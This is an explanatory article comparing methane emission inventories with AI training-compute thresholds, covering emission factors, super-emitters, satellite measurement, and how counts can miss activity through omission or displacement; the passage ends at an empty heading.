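# What methane inventories and AI training-compute thresholds fail to count

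## What the two counts measure and how activity can escape them

A methane inventory is an official tally of the methane that a country, an industry or a company releases in a year. A training-compute threshold is a number of computer operations above which lawmakers single out an AI model for extra scrutiny. Both use something officials can count in place of something they cannot easily observe. Inventory compilers cannot easily measure the gas escaping from millions of scattered places, so they count wells, valves and cattle and multiply by standard rates. AI regulators count the operations used to train a model because they cannot easily tell, before it is finished, what it will be able to do.

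Such a count is useful as long as it rises and falls with what it represents. The evidence on this already goes back a long way for methane, because aircraft and satellites can now measure the gas itself. Lawmakers wrote the first AI thresholds only a few years ago, and developers have since changed how they make capable models.

### Methane and its inventories

Methane is the main ingredient of natural gas. It escapes from oil and gas equipment, coal mines, landfills, rice fields and the stomachs of cattle, and wetlands emit a great deal of it naturally. It lasts about 12 years in the air, compared with centuries for carbon dioxide, but absorbs far more energy while it is there, so cutting emissions soon slows warming. The International Energy Agency's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026) attributes nearly 30% of the warming since the Industrial Revolution to methane and estimates that the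 energy sector released nearly 150 million tonnes in 2025, mostly from oil, gas and coal operations.

Governments compile greenhouse gas inventories partly because the Paris Agreement requires every party to submit one regularly, using methods accepted by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate-science body. These methods are meant to produce accurate estimates rather than cautious ones. According to the IPCC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a good inventory contains "neither over- nor under-estimates so far as can be judged". Governments also start from these figures when they set targets or check whether a leak-repair rule worked.

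*Introduction to National GHG Inventories* (Goodwin, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019) describes a national inventory as covering emissions that result from human activity on the country's territory or in offshore areas under its jurisdiction. Compilers estimate each small category and add up the results. They settle some borderline cases by convenience. For example, emissions from petrol count where the driver buys it, because sales figures are better than records of where cars go. Compilers report emissions from international shipping and aviation fuel separately, outside the national total.

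Compilers usually have no measurement of the gas, so they multiply an amount of activity by an emission factor, the standard amount of gas they assume escapes per unit of activity, such as a well or valve. Researchers call a total built up from sources in this way a bottom-up estimate. A top-down estimate starts from the gas measured in the air and works back to the emissions that would explain it. The two kinds of estimate still differ. According to the IEA's *Methane data and transparency continue to improve*, the IEA's own estimate, which draws on measurement campaigns and satellite data, is considerably higher than official reporting implies.

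### Counting a model's arithmetic

The unit for AI is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on the kind of number that computers use for decimals. A FLOP count is a total, like kilometres driven, and is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work through an example with Nvidia's A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

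The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching it would take about 53,000 of those chips running for a week, or about 5,300 running for ten weeks. Real chips fall short of their rated speed, so a real run needs more chips or more time. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to calculate the total: from the hardware, as above, or from the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and the amount of data that passed through them.

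Training compute is the total number of operations used to make a model. Which operations count depends on the rule.

### How developers make and run a language model

The first stage of training is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Developers feed it billions or trillions of examples, and the training software adjusts its parameters slightly whenever it predicts badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot but is not yet very good at following instructions or working through problems.

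Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In part of it, the model keeps learning to imitate examples, but from smaller and better-chosen sets. The most relevant part here is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to how well it did. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so developers can run this process at scale without a person grading each attempt.

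Inference compute, the computation spent running a model, is used during training as well as after it. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce an attempt before software can score it, and producing it means running the model just as a customer would. Developers also run models to write synthetic data for training. The chip does the same work in all these cases, but whether that work is counted depends on what the developer wanted it for.

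Another shortcut is distillation, which trains a smaller or newer model (the student) to imitate the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student's training run can use little compute because much of its ability comes from the teacher's training. A rule that counts only the student's run leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

Once the developer puts the model into a product or gives it to staff, every answer uses inference compute. So-called reasoning models use much more of it than earlier models did because they write out long intermediate steps before answering, which improves their performance on hard problems. Developers also add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, repeated attempts or copies of itself to work with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system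 that adds a chat interface, web access and other components. Neither the inference nor the added software increases the model's training compute.

Until recently, most improvement in AI models came from making them larger and doing more pre-training. Since January 2025, according to the same review, improvement has come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the models are used.

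### Why lawmakers chose training compute

The case for measuring training compute was good, and much of it still holds. Heim and Koessler start from scaling laws, the observation that a model's prediction errors fall steadily as developers use more computation to train it. Models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if they fail or people misuse them. Training compute is also easy to calculate, and a company that rents out chips can confirm roughly how much a customer used without seeing the customer's code.

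The main advantage of a compute threshold is probably timing. Developers plan large training runs and set aside the chips in advance, so a regulator can learn that a model will cross the threshold before the model exists. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to risk, but someone has to build the model first. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend the threshold as an initial filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, and advise against using it alone to decide what safeguards a developer must adopt.

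EU lawmakers were similarly modest in the AI Act's preamble, calling training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" (*Recital 111*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). They add that the threshold should change as technology does and that capability tests should supplement it.

When the Act was drafted, counting pre-training compute came close to counting all training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, wrote in a 2025 article with policy staff from Google DeepMind that pre-training then made up 90–99% of the total. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for leaving out later fine-tuning, since it usually took only about 1% as much computation as pre-training. That argument is dated because developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning.

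Several laws count reinforcement learning toward their compute thresholds, though critics sometimes conclude that the thresholds ignore it. The EU's wording, for example, covers computation on any activity meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. The thresholds clearly miss activity after training.

A methane inventory counts tonnes of the gas people are worried about, so an inventory that misses gas is wrong. Training compute, counted in FLOP, is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, so a developer can report it exactly and the figure can still be a poor guide to what the model can do.

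### Omission and displacement

Suppose an airline weighs suitcases at the check-in desk and charges for every kilogram over 23. Its total for the weight passengers bring aboard can be too low for three reasons. Nobody weighs hand luggage, so a heavy backpack isn't counted. The scale may read too low, so the airline records a 26-kilogram suitcase as 22. And a passenger who knows about the charge may move some books from the suitcase to their coat pockets.

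The backpack and the faulty scale are examples of omission, where the count never covered the activity or always underestimated it. The books are an example of displacement, where activity moves out of the count because the count exists.

A methane count can leave out a source or underestimate one it includes. Reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams emit around 14 million tonnes of methane a year by some estimates, but the IEA leaves them out of its tracker because it lacks data. Gas cookers in Latin America are counted, but researchers who measured them directly found emissions six to 19 times higher than the IPCC's default factors, which national inventories use. A government using those factors could know exactly how many cookers the country has and still report a small fraction of their emissions.

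An error of this second kind is easy to miss because the uncertainty range printed beside an inventory figure mostly covers random variation. The IPCC says compilers should find and remove bias beforehand, since they have no way to quantify it. If they do not know that a factor is far too low, the range will not reflect the error.

Both kinds have counterparts in AI. Training compute excludes the computation a model uses while serving customers. It often includes reinforcement learning, but a rule that adds up operations gives reinforcement learning operations the same weight as pre-training operations. Epoch AI argues that training a model to reason has recently added much more capability per operation than pre-training. If so, the count includes reinforcement learning but understates its effect on capability. Displacement would occur if a developer deliberately kept a training run just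 below the threshold and made up the difference with inference compute.

An omission can also grow without anyone moving activity out of the count. Training-compute thresholds have never counted inference compute, and this omission matters more now that models work on a problem for hours instead of answering at once. A widening gap is therefore poor evidence of avoidance. To show displacement, someone needs an estimate of what people would have done without the count.

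Carbon accountants use the term "activity shifting" only for displacement that a project causes. In the IPCC's 2000 special report, *Land Use, Land-Use Change and Forestry*, it means that a project pushes the activity causing the carbon loss outside the project's boundary. In the report's example, a conservation project protects a forest that farmers would have cleared, so they clear other land instead. If they would have cleared that other land anyway, the carbon would still be lost, but the clearing would not count as activity shifting.

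The wider term is leakage, which also includes indirect effects through prices. The causal condition applies to leakage too. Verra's *VCS Program Definitions* (2025), part of the rules of a carbon-credit programme, limits it to changes in emissions outside the boundary that are "attributable to the project". These terms were developed for individual projects, but the IPCC notes that leakage can cross other kinds of boundary, so it is fair to apply the idea to a national rule. In discussions of methane, "displacement" avoids confusion with gas leaking from pipes.

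The distinction between omission and displacement matters because the remedies differ. An airline can fix a faulty scale by recalibrating it. If passengers are stuffing their pockets, the airline can start weighing coats, but passengers will still have a reason to move things and will look for another place that isn't weighed. Calling a gap displacement rather than omission also claims that people changed their behavior in response to a rule, and that claim needs evidence.

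### The questions to ask, in order

Six questions can help judge whether a count still covers what it is meant to represent. Their order matters because each answer depends on the earlier ones.

1. **What do officials count?** The answer is in the text of the rule, including its list of exclusions. Arguments about AI thresholds often go wrong here, when people assume a boundary that the law does not draw.
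2. **What escapes?** This covers activity outside the boundary and also activity inside it that enters at too low a rate.
3. **How much?** A gap matters when it is large enough to change a decision. For methane the answer comes in tonnes. For AI it has to come in capability, which has no agreed unit.
4. **Why?** The choice is between omission and displacement, and it turns on timing and on what people would have done without the rule.
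5. **How can outsiders check?** A figure that only the reporting company can verify is a declaration. Aircraft can fly over a gas field without asking the operator for its records, and it is much less obvious what the equivalent would be for a data centre.
6. **What should change?** Officials might correct a rate, move the boundary, or add a different test alongside the count. If nobody can check the wider boundary, moving it mostly produces more declarations.

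## How methane inventories are calculated and why they miss super-emitters

### From a count of wells to a national total

In a primer on its guidelines, the IPCC (2008) writes the calculation for each kind of source as a single equation, in which activity data are a year's figures for something such as wells drilled:

Emissions = activity data × emission factor

The IPCC's 2019 revision of its inventory guidelines has a default factor of 6.63 tonnes of methane for each new onshore oil well that a company completes by hydraulic fracturing (cracking the rock with high-pressure fluid) without burning or capturing the gas that comes up. If the company burns or captures the gas, the factor is 0.81 tonnes. A country with 1,000 such wells a year would report 6,630 tonnes in the first case and 810 in the second, without anyone having to visit a well. But the people compiling the inventory need to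 know which practice companies follow, because a wrong guess changes the result about eightfold. Some governments thought the new exploration factors were premature, and the IPCC recorded their objection in a footnote.

The IPCC sorts its methods into three tiers. Tier 1 multiplies national statistics, usually the volume of oil or gas, by default factors from the IPCC's tables. The IPCC warns that Tier 1 results for oil and gas "may easily be in error by an order-of-magnitude or more" and calls the method a last resort. Tier 2 uses the same calculation, but with factors from the country's own studies. Under Tier 3, compilers work facility by facility, using lists of equipment, analyses of the gas, and records of blow-outs and pipeline ruptures.

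Even Tier 3 does not require measuring every source. The IPCC's list of data for Tier 3 includes national factors for equipment leaks, so a compiler could count every valve in a country and still multiply the total by an assumed leak rate. The IPCC notes that measurement campaigns are slow and very costly, and some sources, such as tanks, are dangerous to get close to.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long produced one of the more detailed inventories, with 112 separate sources in oil and gas production alone. To estimate leaks at wellheads, compilers multiply the average rate at which a leaking valve emits methane by the share of valves that leak and the number of valves on a wellhead. They do the same for connectors and open-ended pipes, add the results to get a factor for one wellhead, and multiply that by the number of wellheads. If the leak rate they use for valves is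 half the true rate, the national total for leaking valves will also be half what it should be.

### Where the factors come from

Rutherford, Sherwin and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production emissions inventories*, traced the EPA's leak factors to two 1996 reports, which summarise earlier fieldwork from only two measurement campaigns. The campaign in the eastern United States supplied about 100 measured leaks, at a time when the East produced under 5% of the country's gas. By the time the paper was written, the East produced about 28%, so the same leaks represented far more gas.

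The EPA estimated emissions from western wells with a statistical method based on 445 measurements, some of them from refineries and fuel terminals. Using newer data, Rutherford and colleagues estimate that the average western gas wellhead emits 3.4 kg of methane a day, compared with the EPA's estimate of 0.7 kg. Leaking valves, connectors and open-ended pipes emit five to seven times as much in the newer data as in the EPA's, although a smaller share of them leak. Rutherford and colleagues speculate that the original crews may have picked unrepresentative equipment, or that the industry may have changed, since most US oil and gas now comes from shale, unlike in the 1990s.

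Other countries use some of the same numbers. The IPCC derived its default factors from the inventories of the United States, Canada, Australia, Germany and a few others, and some of its factors for oil and gas production come from the same datasets as the EPA's. A government that has never measured emissions from its own wells may therefore be using leak rates for American equipment from the early 1990s. Rutherford and colleagues could not say how much error this adds worldwide, because too few countries have measurements to compare.

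### Why a small sample usually comes out too low

An emission factor is an average, and a small sample can make it wrong, as old data can. In many oil and gas regions, a few sites emit most of the gas, and a small sample will usually miss them. Thirty visits would be enough if every site leaked about the same amount.

In a hypothetical gas field with 1,000 sites, 995 emit 1 kg of methane an hour and five emit 300 kg each. The true total is 995 + 1,500 = 2,495 kg an hour, or about 2.5 kg per site. If a crew measures 30 sites at random, there is an 86% chance that it misses all five big emitters. Every measurement is then 1 kg an hour, so the emission factor is 1 kg per site and the calculated total is 1,000 kg an hour, which is 40% of the true total.

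The crew has a 13% chance of finding exactly one of the five. If it does, the average rises to about 11 kg per site and the estimated total to about 11,000, more than four times too high. No sample of 30 can produce an estimate close to 2,495. The procedure is statistically unbiased, because the estimates averaged over every possible sample equal the true total, but about six times in seven the estimate is far too low.

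The crew also can't tell from its measurements that it missed the five big emitters. The thirty measurements are identical, so the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. The crew would have to visit about 450 sites to have a 95% chance of including even one of the big emitters.

Super-emitters are harder to find when their emissions are intermittent. Suppose every site in the field emits 1 kg an hour for nearly the whole year and 300 kg an hour for about 44 hours, when something sticks open. The average total is still 2,495 kg an hour, and a crew that visits 30 sites still has an 86% chance of seeing nothing unusual. But a site that emits 1 kg an hour on Tuesday may emit 300 on Thursday, so nobody can draw up a list of the worst sites. The IEA's *Recent insights from methane emissions studies* describes a satellite study in which oil and gas sites were emitting only about 15% of the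 time, compared with 47% for coal sites.

In the invented field, 0.5% of sites emit 60% of the gas. In real fields, the share attributed to the largest sources depends on where researchers measure and which instruments they use. Gas Outlook's *Methane emissions from oil and gas 3x higher than official estimates* reports that a Stanford team's aerial surveys found under 2% of the sources surveyed produced 50–80% of emissions in four US regions. By contrast, a study the IEA describes used fixed sensors at 940 US production facilities and found that releases above 100 kg an hour made up only 10–20% of the total.

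That result is a good reason not to blame super-emitters for everything. It gives less support to relying on small samples, because the threshold of 100 kg an hour is high. A site emitting 50 kg an hour falls below it but still emits fifty times as much as the ordinary site in the example. If such sites are rare, 30 visits will probably miss them too.

### What measurements of whole sites showed

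By 2012, published estimates of methane emissions from US natural gas disagreed so much that researchers broadly agreed they needed better data, and they spent the next four years collecting it. *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2018) combined the results.

"Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain" (2018) used measurements of whole facilities for most of the supply chain, instead of adding up emissions from individual parts such as valves. The measurements came mainly from crews who worked downwind and gave operators little or no warning. They captured everything a site was emitting, including gas from a hatch that nobody expected to be open. The researchers then scaled up from the full range of measured sites, keeping the rare high values. They estimated that the supply chain emitted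 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, equal to 2.3% of US gas production. The EPA's estimate was 8.1 million tonnes, and the two uncertainty ranges did not overlap.

| Part of the supply chain, 2015 | Alvarez and colleagues (million tonnes) | EPA inventory (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Gathering | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Processing | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Transmission and storage | 1.8 | 1.4 |
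| Local distribution | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Oil refining and transport | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Total | 13 | 8.1 |

The last two segments match because the team had too little new data and copied the EPA's numbers. Most of the gap is in production, meaning the wells and the equipment beside them.

The team checked its totals against top-down estimates for nine producing areas that together supplied about a third of US gas. The two sets differed by 11% on average, with a 95% range from −17% to +41%. That range is wide enough that either method could have a sizeable error. Still, roadside measurements and aircraft surveys of whole basins are likely to have different errors, so their rough agreement is good evidence that the EPA's total was too low.

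Alvarez and colleagues think the main cause is equipment that isn't working as it should. They cite a survey in which researchers flew an infrared camera over about 8,000 production sites. About 4% of the sites had a plume large enough for the camera to detect, which meant roughly 3 to 10 kg an hour or more, several times what an average site emits. Hatches and vents on storage tanks accounted for 90% of the detected plumes, which were too frequent for routine operation to explain.

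On-site crews collecting data for emission factors could easily have missed such failures. They need the operator's permission to enter, which operators with clean sites may be more willing to give. Workers are also likely to be more careful, or to make repairs, when they know a measurement team is coming. Alvarez and colleagues could not determine how large this effect is.

They considered whether the factors were out of date. When they rebuilt the production inventory with recent measurements of individual components, the total was within about 10% of the EPA's, so they concluded that old factors alone were unlikely to explain the gap.

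### Which equipment accounts for the gap

Rutherford and colleagues disagreed and built a new inventory for onshore production, using about 3,700 measurements of individual components from six studies. For each piece of equipment, their program drew leaks at random from these measurements, according to how many components the equipment has and how often they leak. It did this for about a million wells and repeated the process 100 times. Drawing from actual measurements kept the rare, very large leaks in the calculation.

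The result was 6.6 million tonnes for 2015, against 3.6 million in the EPA's inventory for the same segment. Storage tanks accounted for 2.3 million tonnes more than the EPA had estimated, and equipment leaks for 1.4 million more. Together these exceed the 3 million tonne gap because the EPA's figures for some other sources were higher. The largest 5% of emission events released about as much gas as the difference between the two inventories.

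Because an inventory built from components could reproduce totals from whole sites, Rutherford and colleagues concluded that the bottom-up method itself was probably not at fault and that it needed better data. An earlier success, which they did not emphasize, supports this conclusion. The EPA's inventory had largely missed gathering pipelines and stations until researchers measured them, and by 2018 its figure was close to that of Alvarez and colleagues.

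The two teams disagree less than they seem to. Multiplying an average by a count gives the right total if the average is right, and in the invented field a factor of 2.495 kg per site would give the exact total. Rutherford and colleagues showed that enough measurements can bring the factor close to the true average. Alvarez and colleagues explained why compilers rarely have those measurements. The two teams probably got different results from component data because of tanks, whose failures are the hardest to measure on site.

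The later study's largest correction, for tanks, also has the narrowest evidence. All the tank measurements come from one project around Fort Worth, Texas, where the city's authorities gave researchers unusual access. Other ground and aerial surveys confirm that tank hatches are often open, but they do not show that tanks elsewhere leak at the Fort Worth rate. The study's range of 6.1 to 7.1 million tonnes reflects only the variation from randomly drawing measurements, not the uncertainty about whether Fort Worth's tanks are typical.

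### Failed equipment and low factors

The missing gas therefore has two causes, which call for different repairs.

Storage tanks are the main example of failed equipment. Oil enters the tank from higher-pressure equipment, and the drop in pressure makes gas bubble out. A well-run site may flare or recover this gas, but it escapes into the air if a worker leaves the hatch on top of the tank open or the hatch's seal fails. The EPA takes its tank figures from operators, who use software to calculate how much gas should come off the oil. The only failure it clearly includes is a stuck valve upstream, which it assumes affects about 2% of tanks. Rutherford and colleagues used direct measurements of open hatches, rust holes and faulty relief valves. Both the size and frequency of these releases were about ten times higher than the EPA's figures, so the estimated emissions were nearly a hundred times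 higher.

A flare that goes out has a similar effect. The IPCC says compilers typically assume that a flare at a production site destroys 98% of the gas. If 1,000 kg of gas reaches the flare each hour, 20 kg escapes while the flare is lit, and all 1,000 kg escapes when it is out. A flare that is unlit for just 2% of the year would therefore emit about twice the standard estimate. In the US, however, Rutherford and colleagues did not find flares to be a main reason for the gap.

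The wellhead factor of 0.7 kg a day has a different kind of error. Even without a major failure, a well's valves and connectors leak more than the old sample suggested. Compilers can correct this by updating the number in an existing category. For the tanks, they would need a new factor for failed controls, based on repeated measurements, because how often hatches stand open depends on how well operators look after them.

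The IPCC's guidelines include an entry for "anomalous leak events" and give the example of Aliso Canyon, a Californian gas storage site where a well leaked from 2015 into 2016. A compiler can add such a leak because people noticed it and estimated its size, but nobody files a report about a hatch left open over a weekend at an unstaffed site.

### The case for calculating anyway

Inventory compilers have good reasons to keep the method, most obviously its low cost. Tier 1 needs only statistics that most governments already have, so any country can produce an estimate. The IPCC designed the guidelines so that countries with little money or experience could use methods comparable to those of richer countries. If each government measured only what it could afford to, differences in reported emissions might reflect the instruments used more than the actual emissions.

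Calculation also helps identify where emissions come from. A plane circling a gas field can measure the field's total, but an official writing a rule needs to know whether the gas comes from tanks, compressors or valves. The Obama administration used the inventory's breakdown for this purpose in its methane strategy. Rutherford and colleagues also relied on an inventory of components when they challenged the EPA's numbers and traced the gap to tanks and leaks.

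A breakdown by source can still mislead if its emission rates are wrong. In the EPA's inventory, the two largest sources were equipment leaks and pneumatic controllers, which use gas pressure to work valves. The infrared survey of 8,000 sites detected neither. It could detect only large plumes, so the many small releases may still add up to a lot. But an official who relied on the inventory alone would have had little reason to start with tank hatches.

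Fixed emission factors can hide changes in emissions over time. The IPCC wants year-to-year changes in an inventory to reflect real changes in emissions, and tells countries to use the same method throughout where possible. But with a fixed factor, the calculated total follows the number of wells and tanks. If every operator started closing hatches, or stopped closing them, the total would stay the same until someone revised the factor. The IPCC does ask compilers to review their factors periodically, and the EPA says its standard process is to update the inventory when better data arrive.

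That process has stalled. Lyon (2026), in *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas*, reports that the EPA failed to release its inventory two years running. David Lyon works at the Environmental Defense Fund, a US campaign group, and took part in both the 2018 and the 2021 studies. His organisation obtained the finished 2025 edition through a freedom-of-information request. A University of Maryland centre then compiled its own inventory up to 2024 using the EPA's published methods and data, so it probably carries over any errors that remained in the EPA's factors.

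## What aircraft and satellites found, and what regulators did with it

Aircraft and satellites measure methane in the air, so researchers can use them to check an inventory without relying on its emission factors. Every instrument misses some of the gas, and much of the disagreement over the industry's emissions arises because different instruments miss different parts of it.

### From sunlight to an emission rate

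Methane absorbs infrared light at particular wavelengths. Sunlight passes down through the air, bounces off the ground and travels back up to the satellite. The more methane the sunlight passes through, the less light arrives at those wavelengths. A spectrometer on board splits the light by wavelength and records how much is missing.

MethaneSAT, a satellite that the Environmental Defense Fund developed with partners, worked this way from March 2024 until its operators lost contact in June 2025. *Surveying methane point-source super-emissions across oil and gas basins with MethaneSAT* (Guanter, Roger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the satellite's software used carbon dioxide as a reference. Haze or a hill changes the length of the light's path, but this affects the measurements of both gases in about the same proportion, so comparing them cancels most of the error. The result is a methane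 column, the average share of methane in all the dry air above a patch of ground, which is normally about 1,900 parts per billion.

A column is an amount of gas, and an emission rate also needs the wind, which carries the gas away. For one pixel of the image, the calculation is roughly:

Emission rate = extra methane fraction × 16/29 × wind speed × pixel width × mass of air above each square metre

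The air above a square metre of ground has a mass of about 10,200 kg, so a wind of 3 metres a second carries about 6.1 million kg of air across a pixel 200 metres wide every second. Methane concentration is measured in parts per billion by number of molecules, and a methane molecule has 16/29 of the mass of an average air molecule. If the air has 50 parts per billion more methane than the air upwind, the extra methane therefore comes to 0.17 kg a second, or about 600 kg an hour. If the wind was really 4 metres a second, the true rate is a third higher. Nobody measures the wind at most sites, so researchers take it from weather models, and errors in the wind speed are often a large part of the error in the emission estimate.

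The same equation explains why satellites differ so much in their detection limits, the smallest emission rates they can reliably detect. That leak of 600 kg an hour would add about 330 parts per billion to the column in a pixel 30 metres wide, which is easy to spot, but less than two parts per billion in a pixel 6 km wide, which is too little to distinguish from noise. Detection is also harder in strong wind, which thins the plume, and over dark ground, which reflects less light.

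| Satellite | Pixel size | What it covers | Smallest single source it can usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI | 7 × 5.5 km | The whole world, daily | About 25,000 kg an hour |
| MethaneSAT | 100 × 400 m | Areas at least 200 km wide | 500 kg an hour at best, 1,300 on average |
| GHGSat | About 25–30 m | Chosen sites | About 100–200 kg an hour |
| Tanager-1 | About 30 m | Chosen areas | About 100 kg an hour |

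TROPOMI is a European instrument on the Sentinel-5P satellite, GHGSat is a company with 14 satellites, and Carbon Mapper, a non-profit that surveys methane, uses the Tanager-1 satellite. The detection limits assume good conditions. *Single-blind validation of space-based point-source detection and quantification of onshore methane emissions* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which researchers released methane in a desert without telling five analysis teams when or how much. The teams correctly identified 71% of the releases, the smallest of which was about 200 kg an hour.

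MethaneSAT looks poor by this standard, but its designers mainly wanted it to measure an area's total emissions. No satellite in the table can detect a single well leaking 5 kg an hour, but a thousand such wells in one area emit 5 tonnes an hour. This slightly raises the methane concentration over the whole area, and a precise enough instrument can measure the rise.

Calculating emissions from that rise is more complicated than calculating them from a single plume. Williams, Benmergui and colleagues (2026), in *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins*, divided each area into squares 4 km across. They used a weather model to trace the air in every observation back for up to 28 hours and find which squares it had crossed. They then used a statistical program to find the emission rates that best reproduced the whole map, while allowing for methane blown in from outside.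 Researchers call this kind of top-down estimate an inversion.

An inversion estimates total methane emissions from all sources, including cattle and landfills. To find the oil and gas share, Williams and colleagues divided each total mostly according to the proportions in existing inventories, and added large sources that Carbon Mapper had detected. Their oil and gas figures therefore depend partly on the inventories, although their totals do not. This dependence matters much more in California's San Joaquin Valley, where they attribute 24% of the methane to oil and gas, than in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, where the share is 90%.

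### What the largest plumes add up to

The first worldwide surveys could find only very large releases. In *Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Methane Ultra-Emitters* (2021), published in *Science* in 2022, Thomas Lauvaux and colleagues searched TROPOMI images from 2019 and 2020 and found hundreds of such releases from oil and gas operations. They estimated that these released about 8 million tonnes of methane a year, or 8–12% of the industry's global emissions. The survey showed that releases of this size were common enough to matter and that national inventories mostly left them out. It revealed very little about leaks under about 25 tonnes an hour.

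GHGSat's satellites have since found much smaller sources. *Global energy sector methane emissions estimated by using facility-level satellite observations* (2025), a *Science* paper by Jervis and colleagues at the company, estimates that 3,114 oil, gas and coal sites emitted 8.3 million tonnes of methane in 2023. That is 12% of the total in an inventory that maps the emissions countries report, so the inventory's total is about 70 million tonnes. For the places the satellites observed, the share is 24%.

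GHGSat's figure is a minimum, because it leaves out emissions below its detection limit and sites it didn't observe, so it doesn't show that the inventory is several times too high. The IEA puts fossil fuel methane emissions at 124 million tonnes a year. GHGSat found oil and gas sites emitting 16% of the time, but a site may well have been leaking at 50 kg an hour, which is below the detection limit, for the other 84%.

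Jervis and colleagues found that GHGSat's measurements agreed fairly well with the inventory for whole countries, but only weakly for squares about 20 km across. Some of that mismatch is probably because the satellites detect intermittent leaks on some visits and miss them on others. Still, a ministry that used the inventory map to decide where to send repair crews would often send them to the wrong place.

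Tanager-1 helps most with sources that keep emitting. According to the IEA, it identified around 200 highly persistent oil and gas sources in 18 countries between August 2024 and January 2026. Pipeline leaks made up almost 40% of their emissions, followed by flaring and leaks from storage tanks.

### What whole basins emit

A survey of plumes gives only a minimum because it misses small leaks, so checking an inventory's total requires an estimate that includes them. One approach is to fly over a large share of the equipment and model the leaks the plane cannot detect. A Stanford team led by Evan Sherwin did this with almost a million aerial measurements of wells, pipelines and other facilities in six US regions that produced 52% of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas. Gas Outlook reports that these regions lost almost 3% of the gas they produced, about three times the share the EPA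 assumed. Losses ranged from 0.75% in Pennsylvania's part of the Appalachian basin to 9.6% in New Mexico's part of the Permian. About half the methane came from midstream equipment, which gathers, processes and transports the gas after it leaves the well.

MethaneSAT extended this kind of comparison to other countries. In February 2026 its team published a first assessment, in which oil and gas emissions were 50% higher overall than in two inventories, the EPA's and the global research database EDGAR. In basins where gas supplied at least a fifth of the energy produced, MethaneSAT measured three times as much methane as the inventories listed, but in basins that produced mostly oil, it measured 30% less than they listed.

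Multiplying every inventory figure by 1.5 would therefore be a bad correction. If an inventory lists 100 tonnes for an oil basin that emits 70, the multiplier raises the figure to 150, more than double the true amount. The split also makes it less likely that the satellite simply reads too high, because that bias would push the measurements above the inventories everywhere.

Published accounts of MethaneSAT's coverage differ. Its team describes 221 scenes from 45 regions that supply half the world's onshore oil and gas, while the IEA describes about 23 basins and roughly a third of global production. *Satellite-derived methane emissions reveal persistent gaps in global oil and gas mitigation*, the satellite's global paper by Omara, Williams and colleagues, explains much of the difference in the number of places. It estimates emissions for 34 of the 45 regions with released data, and it splits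 some basins at national borders, so the Amu Darya basin counts once each for Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan.

The two production shares are closer than they look because one is a share of onshore output and the other is a share of all output. Offshore fields supply more than a quarter of the world's oil and gas, so half of onshore production is a little over a third of the total. The relevant number of regions for comparisons with inventories is 34.

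Omara and colleagues also made a fairer comparison than the first assessment did. They used the inventories that countries report to the UN and, because the latest mapped figures were for 2020, scaled them to each region's production in 2024. This raised the inventory total by about 25%. Without such an adjustment, growth in the industry accounts for some of the apparent gap.

That problem affects the best-known result, for the Permian. Williams and colleagues estimate that oil and gas operations there emitted 408 tonnes of methane an hour in 2024–2025, with a 95% range of 303 to 516. This is about four times the EPA's figure for 2020. Even if the EPA's figure had grown by half since then, the satellite estimate would still be 2.7 times as high. Other researchers' recent estimates from TROPOMI are similar. That agreement matters because the Environmental Defense Fund, whose staff did much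 of the MethaneSAT analysis, campaigns for methane rules.

In Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*, the Stanford earth scientist Rob Jackson objected that the February assessment gave a single emissions intensity for each basin, without an uncertainty range. Williams and colleagues published ranges for six regions in a May journal article. The gaps between their estimates and existing inventories varied from small to far larger than in the Permian. In the part of Turkmenistan they studied, total emissions were more than five times as high as in two global inventories. In the Zagros region of Iran, total emissions were broadly in line with the EDGAR inventory.

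The Salata Institute's *Worldwide National Methane Emissions*, a separate estimate from TROPOMI data covering 161 countries, found that oil and gas emissions in 2023 were 32% above what countries had reported to the UN. Agreement was often much worse for individual countries, 44 of which had emissions from all human sources more than 50% above their reported totals. The exact global gap is still uncertain, but estimates from two satellites with different designs are both in the tens of per cent.

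The satellite data also show differences that a fixed emission factor would hide. In 2021, New Mexico adopted rules that require companies to limit venting and flaring, look for leaks regularly and capture 98% of their gas by the end of 2026. Texas has no equivalent. In the Delaware sub-basin, which crosses the border, Williams and colleagues estimate that methane emissions equal 1.0% of the gas sold on the New Mexico side and 2.8% on the Texas side. The shared sub-basin rules out the crudest geological explanations for this gap, but differences in the age of the wells or access to pipelines could still contribute. TROPOMI estimates provide better evidence that the rules helped, with New Mexico's rate falling from 4.5% in 2019 to 2.1% in 2023.

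### How much comes from super-emitters

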